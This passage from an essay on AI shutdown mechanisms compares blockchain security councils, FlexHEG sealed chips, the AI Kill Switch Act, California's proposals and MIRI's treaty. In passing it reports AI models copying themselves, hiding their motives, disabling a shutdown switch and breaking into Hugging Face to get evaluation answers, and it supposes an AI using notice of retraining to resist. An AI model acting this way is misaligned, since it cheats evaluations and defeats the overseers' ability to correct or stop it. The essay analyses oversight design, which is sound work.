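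The two-person rule governs access to nuclear weapons, but the President alone decides whether to use them. War on the Rocks points out that American safeguards concentrate on preventing use before the President authorises it. They do little to stop an unjustified attack that the President orders. Shared control of a machine guards only against misuse by the people who must share it. A company would have the same gap if two engineers had to sign each change but both took orders from one chief executive.

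Commanders who fear that a lock will fail them in war may weaken it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reported that the unlocking code at American missile silos was eight zeros for years. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, cautions that this story confuses permissive action links with the separate controls on launching missiles, though a code that everyone knows would make either control ineffective.

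### Security councils

Blockchain developers have tried to hand control to programs in steps. A rollup is a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum, to make them cheaper, and records the results on Ethereum. A set of programs called a proof system checks those results. Because the programs may have bugs, many rollups have a security council, a group of key holders who can overrule the programs.

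The monitoring group L2BEAT grades rollups by how much power such people keep. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, as updated in July 2025, and Buterin's summary of it set out the main limits:

| Stage | What the council may do | Who must agree | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overrule the programs | A simple majority | None required |
| 1 | Overrule the programs | At least 75% of members | 7 days for upgrades that come from anyone outside the council |
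| 2 | Act only on bugs that the blockchain itself can prove | The council, within that limit | 30 days for other upgrades |

A bug is provable if, for example, two proof systems accept contradictory results. The council may then choose between those results but can't substitute its own. Buterin (2025) adds in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* that at Stage 1 the council must have enough members from outside the main organisation to block a decision.

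Buterin also calculates when a rollup should move up a stage. He assumes that each council member has a 10 per cent chance of being "broken", which covers both signing bad decisions and failing to sign good ones. If the proof system fails with probability p, the whole rollup fails with these probabilities:

- at Stage 0, with a council of seven that needs four signatures, 0.27 per cent
- at Stage 1, with a council of eight that needs six, 3.8 per cent of p, plus 0.002 per cent
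- at Stage 2, with a single proof system that the council can't overrule, p

On these figures, Stage 0 is best only if the programs fail more than about 7 per cent of the time, and removing the council's override is best only if they fail less than about once in 41,000 times. An override that is hard to use is best between those two rates, where most new software would be.

But that conclusion depends on the members being independent, and Buterin warns that they could collude or that one attack could break them all. If the whole council has a 1 per cent chance of failing together, removing the override becomes the better choice once the programs fail less than about 1 per cent of the time. The case for sealing code is therefore much stronger when the council members are alike, although for an AI both probabilities would be guesses.

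A council can also have power over only part of a system. Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* proposes checking results in three different ways and requiring two of them to agree. The council may immediately update one of the three, the checker that runs in protected hardware. This lets it repair that checker quickly, but it could approve a false result only if another checker also failed. Similarly, an AI's operators could be allowed to update one of several independent monitors without being able to disable them all.

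Few rollup teams have given up much control. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* reports that only 8 of the 136 projects that L2BEAT reviewed in mid-2025 had reached Stage 1. The stages measure how much control a team has given up, not whether the system is ready to run without that control. L2BEAT warns against treating a high stage as a certificate of safety, since a team can easily publish a Stage 2 rollup with badly tested code.

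### A freeze that was really a transfer

In April 2026, attackers stole about 292 million dollars from a cryptocurrency project called Kelp DAO, and some of the money reached Arbitrum, a large rollup. Arbitrum's security council froze 30,766 ether, worth 71.1 million dollars according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

The council's "freeze" redirected the ether rather than stopping it from moving. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council upgraded a contract on Ethereum so that it could impersonate the thief's address, transferred the ether to a holding address, and restored the old contract, all in a single operation. Robby Greenfield, who commented on the announcement, supported the action but pointed out that the same method could impersonate anyone, and said that nine of the twelve council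 members were enough to do it.

The council left the next step to Arbitrum DAO, the token holders who govern the network, and over 90 per cent of their votes favoured releasing the money to a recovery fund. By then, creditors who had won court judgments against North Korea also wanted the money, and Charlie Gerstein served a restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO for them (*[Constitutional] AIP*). The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that a court order might block the transfer. Once people know that a group can move money, courts, creditors and criminals all have a reason to put pressure on it. A true stop-only power would attract fewer claims because its holders would have nothing to hand over.

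### Delays and expiry dates

A waiting period between a decision and its effect gives users time to notice a bad change and leave. Stage 1's seven days and Stage 2's thirty serve this purpose, but they work only if users can leave without the operators' help. IPTF, an Ethereum task force on privacy, cites a 2025 analysis in which 86 per cent of 129 rollup and similar projects allowed instant upgrades. An operator with that power can introduce a bad change and remove users' means of leaving in the same upgrade.

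Many people affected by an AI couldn't leave at all. For example, a citizen whose government uses one to decide on benefits can't switch to another system. A week's delay would still help him if a court or legislature could block the change in that time.

A delay is also harmful in an emergency, which is another reason to treat stopping a system differently from changing it. Critics of Stage 1 worry that six people may not sign fast enough to fix a serious bug. Buterin would therefore let any single council member delay withdrawals for one or two weeks while the others decide. With five holders like those in the table, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 23 per cent. That risk would be alarming if each holder could change the system alone, but here a corrupt holder could only cause a short delay, provided that he can't renew it by himself.

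Someone must also be able to end a stop. The rollup Scroll lets a small group pause the network indefinitely, and at first only a majority of the security council could restart it. According to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*, the remedy was to let a minority of the council restart it too. Alternatively, a pause can expire automatically. Restarting an AI automatically is risky if investigators have found a fault and haven't repaired it, so more signatures should allow a longer stop.

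Permissions, like pauses, can expire. A system might run only while it holds a licence that its overseers renew every month. (TEE_HEE instead had a timer that released its passwords after seven days.) When the licence expires, the system stops without anyone sending a command, so a faulty or hostile system can't keep running by ignoring one. But the system also stops if its overseers forget to renew the licence, and letting an aircraft's licence expire in flight is no safer than cutting the power. The system should therefore check before each flight that its licence will outlast the journey.

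The length of the licence is a compromise. With a three-month licence, overseers who lose confidence in a system at a random moment must wait about six and a half weeks on average for it to stop. A one-day licence would stop it much sooner, but an attacker could then shut the system down by blocking the renewal service for only a day.

### Who can see that someone used it

Apple's public log of software versions, like a waiting period, lets outsiders see a change before it affects them. Arbitrum's council had a good reason to disclose its action only afterwards, since a warning would have let the thief move the money, but this meant outsiders could judge the decision only after it had been carried out. Several forum members asked for published rules on when the council may act, and one asked whether authorities have to request such action, as they seemed to have done in this case.

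Publicity works best when the people who hold the override can't erase the record and someone else can replace them. But it can also warn an AI that resists changes to its goals. Such an AI could use a week's notice of retraining to resist, so people may need to stop it first and announce the change while it is off.

It is especially hard to prove that nobody has used an override. A signed licence shows that someone issued it, but failing to find one doesn't show that none was issued, since it may be hidden. Secret instructions to an AI raise the same problem. A complete log helps only if the system refuses every command that isn't in it.

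### A seal that protects the override

An owner can normally remove an override because he has physical possession of the machine. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose to prevent this by sealing the control mechanism inside the hardware. Their design, FlexHEG, puts a powerful AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can see the data and instructions that pass between them.

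The guarantee processor can report on how the owner uses the chip, for example by confirming that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the details. It can also enforce rules, such as a limit on training, by blocking any operation that would break them. If the owner breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

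Depending on the configuration, either the chip's owner alone or a group of governments that must sign together could change the rules. The processor could, for example, require an update every three months and block the chip if the owner doesn't install it. In this design the seal shuts out the chip's owner but leaves other people with a working override, whereas the seal on Colossus shut out everyone.

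Petrie and colleagues regard an expiring licence as the only reliable remote off switch, because an owner controls what reaches his chip and could block any stop signal. Under a licence with shared keys, the holders stop the chip by refusing to sign, so requiring more signatures makes it easier to stop. If a renewal needs four signatures out of five, any two holders can stop the chip by refusing. But it also stops if two holders are unreachable. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable, the chance of such a stop is 8.1 per cent per renewal if nobody tries again. If a renewal needs only one signature, accidental stops are very rare, but the holders can stop the chip only if all five refuse.

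The design has limits that no enclosure can remove. A chip can't detect whether someone using it to search software for weaknesses means to repair or exploit them. Governments that make their own chips could gradually leave an agreement by making some of them without guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need physical inspections, since nobody could justify trusting new hardware completely.

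The same hardware can also weaken an override. FlexHEG's proponents suggest a way to give one country permanent private use of another's AI model on sealed chips. The recipient couldn't modify the model or pass it on, but the developer couldn't revoke access. They see this as a way to reassure a rival, and they acknowledge elsewhere that irrevocable approval is risky because a model's dangers may appear long after its release. Whether a FlexHEG preserves the ability to correct a model therefore depends on who holds the signing keys and what the rules prevent those key holders from changing.

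When Petrie and colleagues wrote about FlexHEGs, nobody had built a complete one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the modules conceptual and recommends pursuing simpler licensing at the same time.

### The dispute over kill switches in chips

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, rejects built-in off switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A Chinese regulator had just summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Nvidia therefore had a reason to reassure customers, but its argument may still be right.

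Reber argues that anyone who breaks into a switch built for a government can use it too. He calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a single point of failure in machines that run hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. He cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption device that kept a way in for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' trust. (The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access.) Reber accepts software that lets owners wipe their own lost phones, because the owner chooses and controls it. He compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

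Petrie and colleagues wrote a few months before Reber and don't answer him directly, but their design addresses some of his points. They want it to be open source so that suspicious buyers can examine it, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) allows for separate parties to make the enclosure and the guarantee processor. These measures answer the complaint about secret back doors. Because the licences expire on their own, there is no stop command for a hacker to send, and nobody can trigger the tamper response remotely. To shut down many chips, an attacker would have to block their renewals until the licences ran out, which would give the owners time to react.

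Reber's objection still applies to the signing keys and the update system. An attacker who stole enough keys could install rules that stopped every chip at once, and a government that held them could do so legally. Requiring several countries to sign makes this harder, but a bug in the guarantee processor might let an attacker bypass the signatures. Such a bug could do more damage if more chips shared the same design.

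To limit that damage, Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset", a kind of bill of rights for chip owners. A chip whose licence had expired could still run small jobs, or programs the authorities had already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model during a dispute between governments. But nobody could reliably force owners to install corrections to the baseline rules, so a loophole might last as long as the chips.

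A FlexHEG that only verifies claims would avoid most of the danger, because its guarantee processor could report on the chip but not stop it. Petrie and colleagues offer this as a full alternative. Governments may find it easier to accept, but they would have to stop a dangerous system by other means, such as ordering the data centre to switch it off.

Reber's argument seems right to me about a secret switch with a single key, but much weaker against an open design with expiring licences and several signatories. In terms of his parking brake comparison, such a licence wouldn't let the dealer brake a moving car, but he could refuse to let it start next month, so the owner would still have reason to care who the dealer was.

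## Laws and treaties to preserve shutdown

An AI company in the United States may legally build a system that it can't switch off. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the office of Congressman Ted Lieu pointed out that nothing requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of stopping them. Lieu's bill would impose that requirement, and there are several competing proposals. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the three main proposals from California and Congress were still not law as of 23 November 2026. Such a law would also limit sealing, because a company couldn't legally give up its ability to stop its system.

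### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) leaves the detailed rules to the Department of Homeland Security, which would act through its cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days the department would have to make large AI companies keep the technical ability to do four things:

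- stop a model's inference, the computation that produces its answers;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security considers risky;
- shut the model down.

The bill doesn't define how shutting a model down differs from stopping its inference. The only power it would require companies to keep is the power to stop a model. But the Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that rely on it to a backup or an earlier version. These measures need some power to modify or replace the system, so a large company could seal very little under a rule that included them.

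A company has to comply only if it meets two thresholds. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. The company must also offer the technology to others, for instance through a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' income.

The Secretary could order a company to act after any of four kinds of "covered incident". The first is sabotage of or interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, apparently whether by the AI or by anyone else. The second is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least 100 million dollars of damage. The third is an AI hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that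 its developer or operator didn't intend. Only the second requires harm, so the government could act before any harm occurred, but only after a warning sign had appeared.

An order under the Act would work as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and orders a proportionate response.
2. The company carries out the order, tells users about it as far as it can, and preserves the model's weights and the records of what the model did.
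3. The company confirms that it has complied, and the department checks this by audit, inspection or similar means. The department also reports to Congress.
4. If the company objects, it has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
5. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

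The duty to preserve the weights is a good one. OpenAI could repair its long-horizon model because it still had the model and the records of its actions. A company that responded to an order by deleting everything would destroy the evidence needed to find the fault.

A company that broke the Act's ordinary rules would face a fine of up to 2 million dollars a day, and one that defied an order would face up to 20 million. A company at the revenue threshold takes in about 1.4 million a day from its AI, so either fine would be ruinous. For a company that earned 40 billion a year, or about 110 million a day, the larger fine would be less than a fifth of its income, and it might prefer to pay for a while rather than comply. The department could then ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

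### Whom the bill would miss

The bill would not cover most builders of sealed agents. The developers of TEE_HEE, who locked themselves out of the chatbot's accounts, would have fallen far below the revenue threshold, and the bill exempts anyone who runs an AI only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A large company that supplied the language model for such an agent would have to be able to suspend the agent's account. But no supplier could cut off an agent that runs a downloaded model inside its own protected hardware.

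Lieu has said that the Act as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes him as calling this "a difficult problem", since a company can't repair a model already on other people's machines. But the bill doesn't expressly exempt these models, so a company that published one and also earned enough from hosting it would presumably have to be able to stop the copies on its own servers.

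Systems that a company uses only internally are another gap. Read literally, the definition covers a company only for technology that it offers to others and that earned 500 million dollars the year before. A model that staff use only for research meets neither condition, and a model released this year had no revenue last year. Lawyers could instead read "technology" to mean a company's whole family of models. The Secretary could settle the question, because the Act requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that. For now, this uncertainty affects the systems most likely to do something new, such as OpenAI's long-horizon model, which showed its fault during internal use. A military that ran its own AI would have no revenue from it, so the robot soldiers that Davidson and colleagues worry about would fall outside the Act.

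The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so the exclusion is sensible for tests that stay contained. But the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began as a test. Semafor reported that OpenAI's models attacked the company to get the answers to an evaluation of their hacking skills. Lieu's office cites this incident as a reason for the bill, yet Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* notes that the exclusion would seem to cover an event like it. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company would rely on those words. Congress could fix this by exempting a test only while its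 effects stay inside the test environment.

The sponsors' second example doesn't fit well either. In June the Department of Commerce used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of the law. But a dangerous ability is not a covered incident, so the new power wouldn't have applied until one of the models did something that counted as one.

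The compute threshold may also shift without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 million dollars' worth of computing power and prices then fall by 30 per cent a year. The same computation would cost 105 million dollars after one year and 73.5 million after two. If the department used current prices, the law would stop covering the model in its second year, even though the model had not changed. If it used prices at the time of training, the law would still cover old models, but a new model that was just as capable might cost too little to be covered.

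Even a company that the Act clearly covers might have a switch that doesn't work. The bill requires the company to maintain the shutdown capability but not to test it, and the department checks only after an order. The standards for how to shut a model down would be voluntary. Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovery. If a shutdown failed during an emergency because of such a defect, the company could apparently repair the switch three weeks later and owe nothing.

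### A company's switch or a government's

A simpler proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act from Republican senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul said AI would be throughout the economy and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He offered a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused it as another delay. The Senate has therefore not voted on the bill itself.

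Kennedy's approach keeps the government from controlling shutdown, but it leaves the decision with a company that loses money for every hour its model is off and may learn of the harm later than its victims do.

California came close to a similar law two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which included halting training and stopping every copy under their control. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's machines. Jackson (2025) writes in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all opposed the bill, partly because of what they called "technically infeasible requirements". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models might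 give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones could be just as dangerous. An expert report for California the next year didn't mention a kill switch.

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, two days after Paul's objection. His executive order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) makes clear that it didn't require anyone to install a switch. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the experts were to consider having an independent organisation continually verify that the switch works. The federal bill lacks this kind of verification.

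California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on time. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its main shutdown proposals: companies would need verified plans for containing risks and stopping their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The company would still have to act first. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's power is meant for cases where a company refuses to act.

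California's proposal improves on the federal bill in several ways. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could issue an order before any harm occurred if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The order would apply at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, adds that companies would draw up their shutdown plans with cloud providers and that the plans would also cover training and autonomous agents. Independent testers would regularly check that a model can't resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Companies would have 48 hours to report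 a serious incident, or 24 if a catastrophe were imminent, while the federal bill allows 15 days.

None of this binds anyone yet. According to Johnson, legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who won California's election to succeed Newsom, has said he intends to work with them on it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already provides for a "stop" button and a safe state, but it applies to AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or credit, whatever the size of the model. The people who oversee the system where it is used control the button, so a bank clerk might be able to halt a credit-scoring program without affecting any other bank. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. For large general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall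 a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. This power is closer to the American idea of a government order, but the article doesn't require providers to build a fast technical means of obeying. The British government has refused calls for a shutdown law of its own.

| Measure | Who decides to stop the system | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or Homeland Security after an incident | Bill in the House |
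| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Blocked from fast passage, no vote on the merits |
| SB 1047 | The company | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's 2026 recommendations | The company, or the state in an emergency | No force until legislators act |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system in use | Law, but its duties start in December 2027 or later |

Some campaigners don't want to wait for legislators. Nagle (2026) reports in *Just the Docs* that four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in November to freeze the development of frontier AI. The court could halt development without a new statute, but its order would depend on the same technical means that the bills are trying to secure.

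### Which switch, and whose

The American bills mostly treat a kill switch as something a developer has. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several levels at which someone could interrupt an AI, from the software it acts through down to the chips and buildings it runs on. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch, can act narrowly or broadly, and may not be the developer. The network and infrastructure rows of the table use the paper's examples, and the other rows apply the same scheme to an ordinary AI service.

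| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Usual owner of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Suspend one customer | Close the service to everyone | The company selling access |
| Model | Disable one ability | Stop every copy on the company's servers | The developer or the host |
| Agent software | Cancel one agent's passwords | Block a whole type of agent program | Whoever runs the agent, or the model's supplier |
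| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses | An internet or cloud provider |
| Infrastructure | Disconnect one chip | Cut off a data centre | The data centre's operator |

The best way to shut down an AI system depends on the incident. If a criminal uses a commercial model to write malicious software, the company can close his account without affecting other users. An agent that has escaped from its test environment without its developer knowing is harder to stop. The developer may be able to shut down only the original copy, and the people who can shut down the others may not know they are hosting them. Feldgoise and colleagues propose that officials identify the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would stop it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. A government that waits until an emergency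 to start this work will lose most of the time it has to respond.

Coordination between companies is the weak point. Suppose an agent has copied itself to machines at five cloud companies, and each company has a 95 per cent chance of finding and stopping its copy within the hour. The chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. With twenty companies, it is about 36 per cent. A single surviving copy may be enough for the agent to spread again, so as the agent reaches more companies, the broad switches become more attractive but also more harmful to everyone else.

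The scheme also shows how incomplete most seals are. TEE_HEE's developers gave up its account, but X, the language-model service and the machine's owner could each still stop it. A law aimed at developers would not give the government any of these ways to stop a system. California's proposal to involve cloud providers goes further, as did SB 1047's rule for computing clusters.

### Programs that belong to nobody

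A smart contract with no pause function has no owner at the program level. European and American law have treated such contracts in opposite ways.

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to be stoppable from the start. Anyone who sells an application that uses such contracts, or deploys them for others as a business, must make sure that a mechanism exists to end or interrupt their operation. But the rule would not have covered an investment fund like the DAO, or an AI agent with a wallet, because neither exists to share data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the article as part of a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws.

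The American case began after it was too late to build in a way to shut the system down. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that mix many users' deposits to hide where the money came from. In 2020, more than a thousand volunteers took part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's power to change the main contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars, and six users sued over the sanctions.

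In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the users. The 1977 sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or entity has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own and keep others from using, and that an immutable contract isn't property because nobody can keep others from using it. They also rejected the Treasury's argument that the programs were legal contracts, because there was no other party to make an agreement with. They wrote that Congress would have to fix any gap in the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

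The ruling interprets one statute and doesn't put sealed programs beyond the law in general. Congress could make it a crime to use a particular contract, and the police can still arrest its users. But neither measure would stop the program, and Tornado Cash kept running throughout the sanctions.

A complete enough seal comes close to protecting a program already running on a public blockchain from the government as well as from its builder. For new programs, the better approach is the European one, which places the duty on the people who deploy a program while there is still someone to hold responsible. A general law for AI agents could do the same by making it illegal to release an agent that holds money or accounts but has no means of being stopped. Small groups could easily evade such a law, but it would at least reach the companies that sell the tools.

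### The case against a government switch

Many Americans are worried enough about AI to support strong measures. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. But he calls it "dangerously unclear" who would activate a shutdown switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified.

People fear political misuse of these powers because the powers are vaguely defined. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI pursues a goal that its makers didn't intend. A chatbot that flatters its users too much could fit that description, and a hostile administration could use such a flaw to shut down the model of a company it disliked. The Secretary must consult two other officials, but all three serve the same President, so the requirement offers less protection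 than it appears to. The bill requires orders to be proportionate but sets no date on which they expire.

On the other hand, the government can already shut models down without a kill switch law, as Anthropic learned in June. A statute that defines the grounds, requires each order to be reported to Congress and lets a court review it protects a company better than an improvised use of export controls. The definitions need tightening, and an order should expire within days unless a judge extends it. With those changes, the federal power would be harder to abuse than existing powers. It would also let officials only stop an AI, not make it work for them.

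Criminals or a foreign state might attack the switch. David Reber, Nvidia's security chief, made this objection to kill switches in chips, where it has some force. It has less force against these bills, because an official would send an order to the company rather than operate the switch directly. The company's staff would carry out the order with controls that most companies need anyway to run their services. Someone could forge an order, so companies would need a reliable way to verify its source. The AI could also attack the switch. Semafor notes that models have already been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling a switch, though some of this happened in tests that Thorstad considers weak evidence of danger. This is a reason to keep the switch outside the system it stops and to test it on models that are actively resisting.

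Rand Paul's question about doctors concerns people who depend on an AI without having chosen the risk. If one model handles prescriptions in a thousand hospitals, shutting it down because of a hacking incident elsewhere could harm patients who had nothing to do with it. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and one suggested measure is to move dependent services to a backup. But a backup works only if somebody has built it and staff still know how to use it. Hospitals should therefore bear part of the duty to prepare, and can practise working without the model for an afternoon. A hospital that can't do this is already vulnerable, because a power cut or a bankruptcy would have the same effect as a government order.

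The hardest objection to the bills is that a model may have copies elsewhere, and the bills don't adequately address it. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that it is difficult to disable a model that already runs on independent outside servers. A shutdown order would work well against a commercial service but poorly against downloaded weights or an agent that keeps moving. The order would still be useful, because for now the most capable models run mostly in large data centres, and an escaped copy also needs expensive machines. But the important decision comes earlier, when a company chooses whether to publish the weights or give an agent the means to copy itself, because no emergency order can reverse that choice.

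Newsom's old worry about false security remains. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a "guaranteed" shutdown capability, but the bill guarantees only that a company will say it has one. People who believe in the switch may accept riskier systems than they otherwise would. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, recommends it partly on those grounds. He argues that developers who can shut down their agents will move faster and "deploy into higher-stakes markets". That is a benefit only if the shutdown mechanism works. Regular drills would help if an independent tester picked a time, ordered a shutdown of part of the service and measured how long it took. The results would be more informative than any certificate, but they would reveal little about an AI capable enough to recognise a drill and cooperate with it.

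### International proposals

Copies of a model may spread to countries where a national shutdown law doesn't apply, so campaigners have tried for some years to establish an international rule that preserves the ability to shut AI systems down.

The Universal Guidelines for AI, published in Brussels in 2018 by a coalition of civil-society groups called The Public Voice, end with a "termination obligation". It requires an institution that has established an AI system to terminate it if human control is no longer possible. The guidelines have no legal force, though the wording has lasted. Because the duty begins only after control is lost, an operator who had sealed a system and could no longer stop it would have a duty he couldn't perform. The obligation therefore works only if another rule already forbids anyone to give up the means of termination.

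The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes something like that earlier rule. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be allowed to do, with real enforcement. One of its suggested examples is a ban on developing systems that people can't immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control of them, which it traces to the 2018 guidelines. This ban would outlaw Colossus before anyone switched it on. It would also outlaw even a harmless agent if it were designed to survive its maker's attempts to stop it. An AI that no one could safely stop at once, such as one flying an airliner, would need an exception or a better definition of "immediately". The deadline is weeks away, and the general promises of human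 control that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen fall well short of what the campaign asks for.

MIRI, the institute behind the early work on corrigibility, proposes stopping the whole field of AI development, not just a single system. In 2025 two of its researchers, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, argued that countries should jointly build an "off switch" for AI development, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous work anywhere. Governments could build it before they agreed on whether to use it. MIRI wants them to use it soon because it expects that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone, and that no one could switch the AI off by then.

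A draft treaty that MIRI published later that year shows what the switch would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors monitor. The two limits fit together. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best, and training runs typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that, so 16 of them would need

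10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the cap. Someone hiding a small cluster in a basement could therefore not get far before better detection, or a colleague with a conscience, caught up with him. The calculation assumes that methods don't improve. If researchers learned to do the same training with a tenth of the computation, the basement would need six months, which is why the draft would restrict some research as well.

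Governments would have to watch nearly all advanced computing, and most of the systems they prevented would have done no harm. The inspectors and the officials who direct them would hold a great deal of power, although spreading that power among rival countries makes it harder for one leader to exploit. A country could also cheat by hiding chips, or leave the agreement once it had learned enough. Whether the agreement is worth these serious drawbacks depends mainly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe MIRI predicts is, and many experts consider it far less likely than MIRI does.

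One advantage of the proposal over every law described so far is that it doesn't need the builder's cooperation or a switch inside the AI. If inspectors know where the chips are and can cut their power, they can stop a sealed system as easily as an open one, unless it has acquired its own power source.
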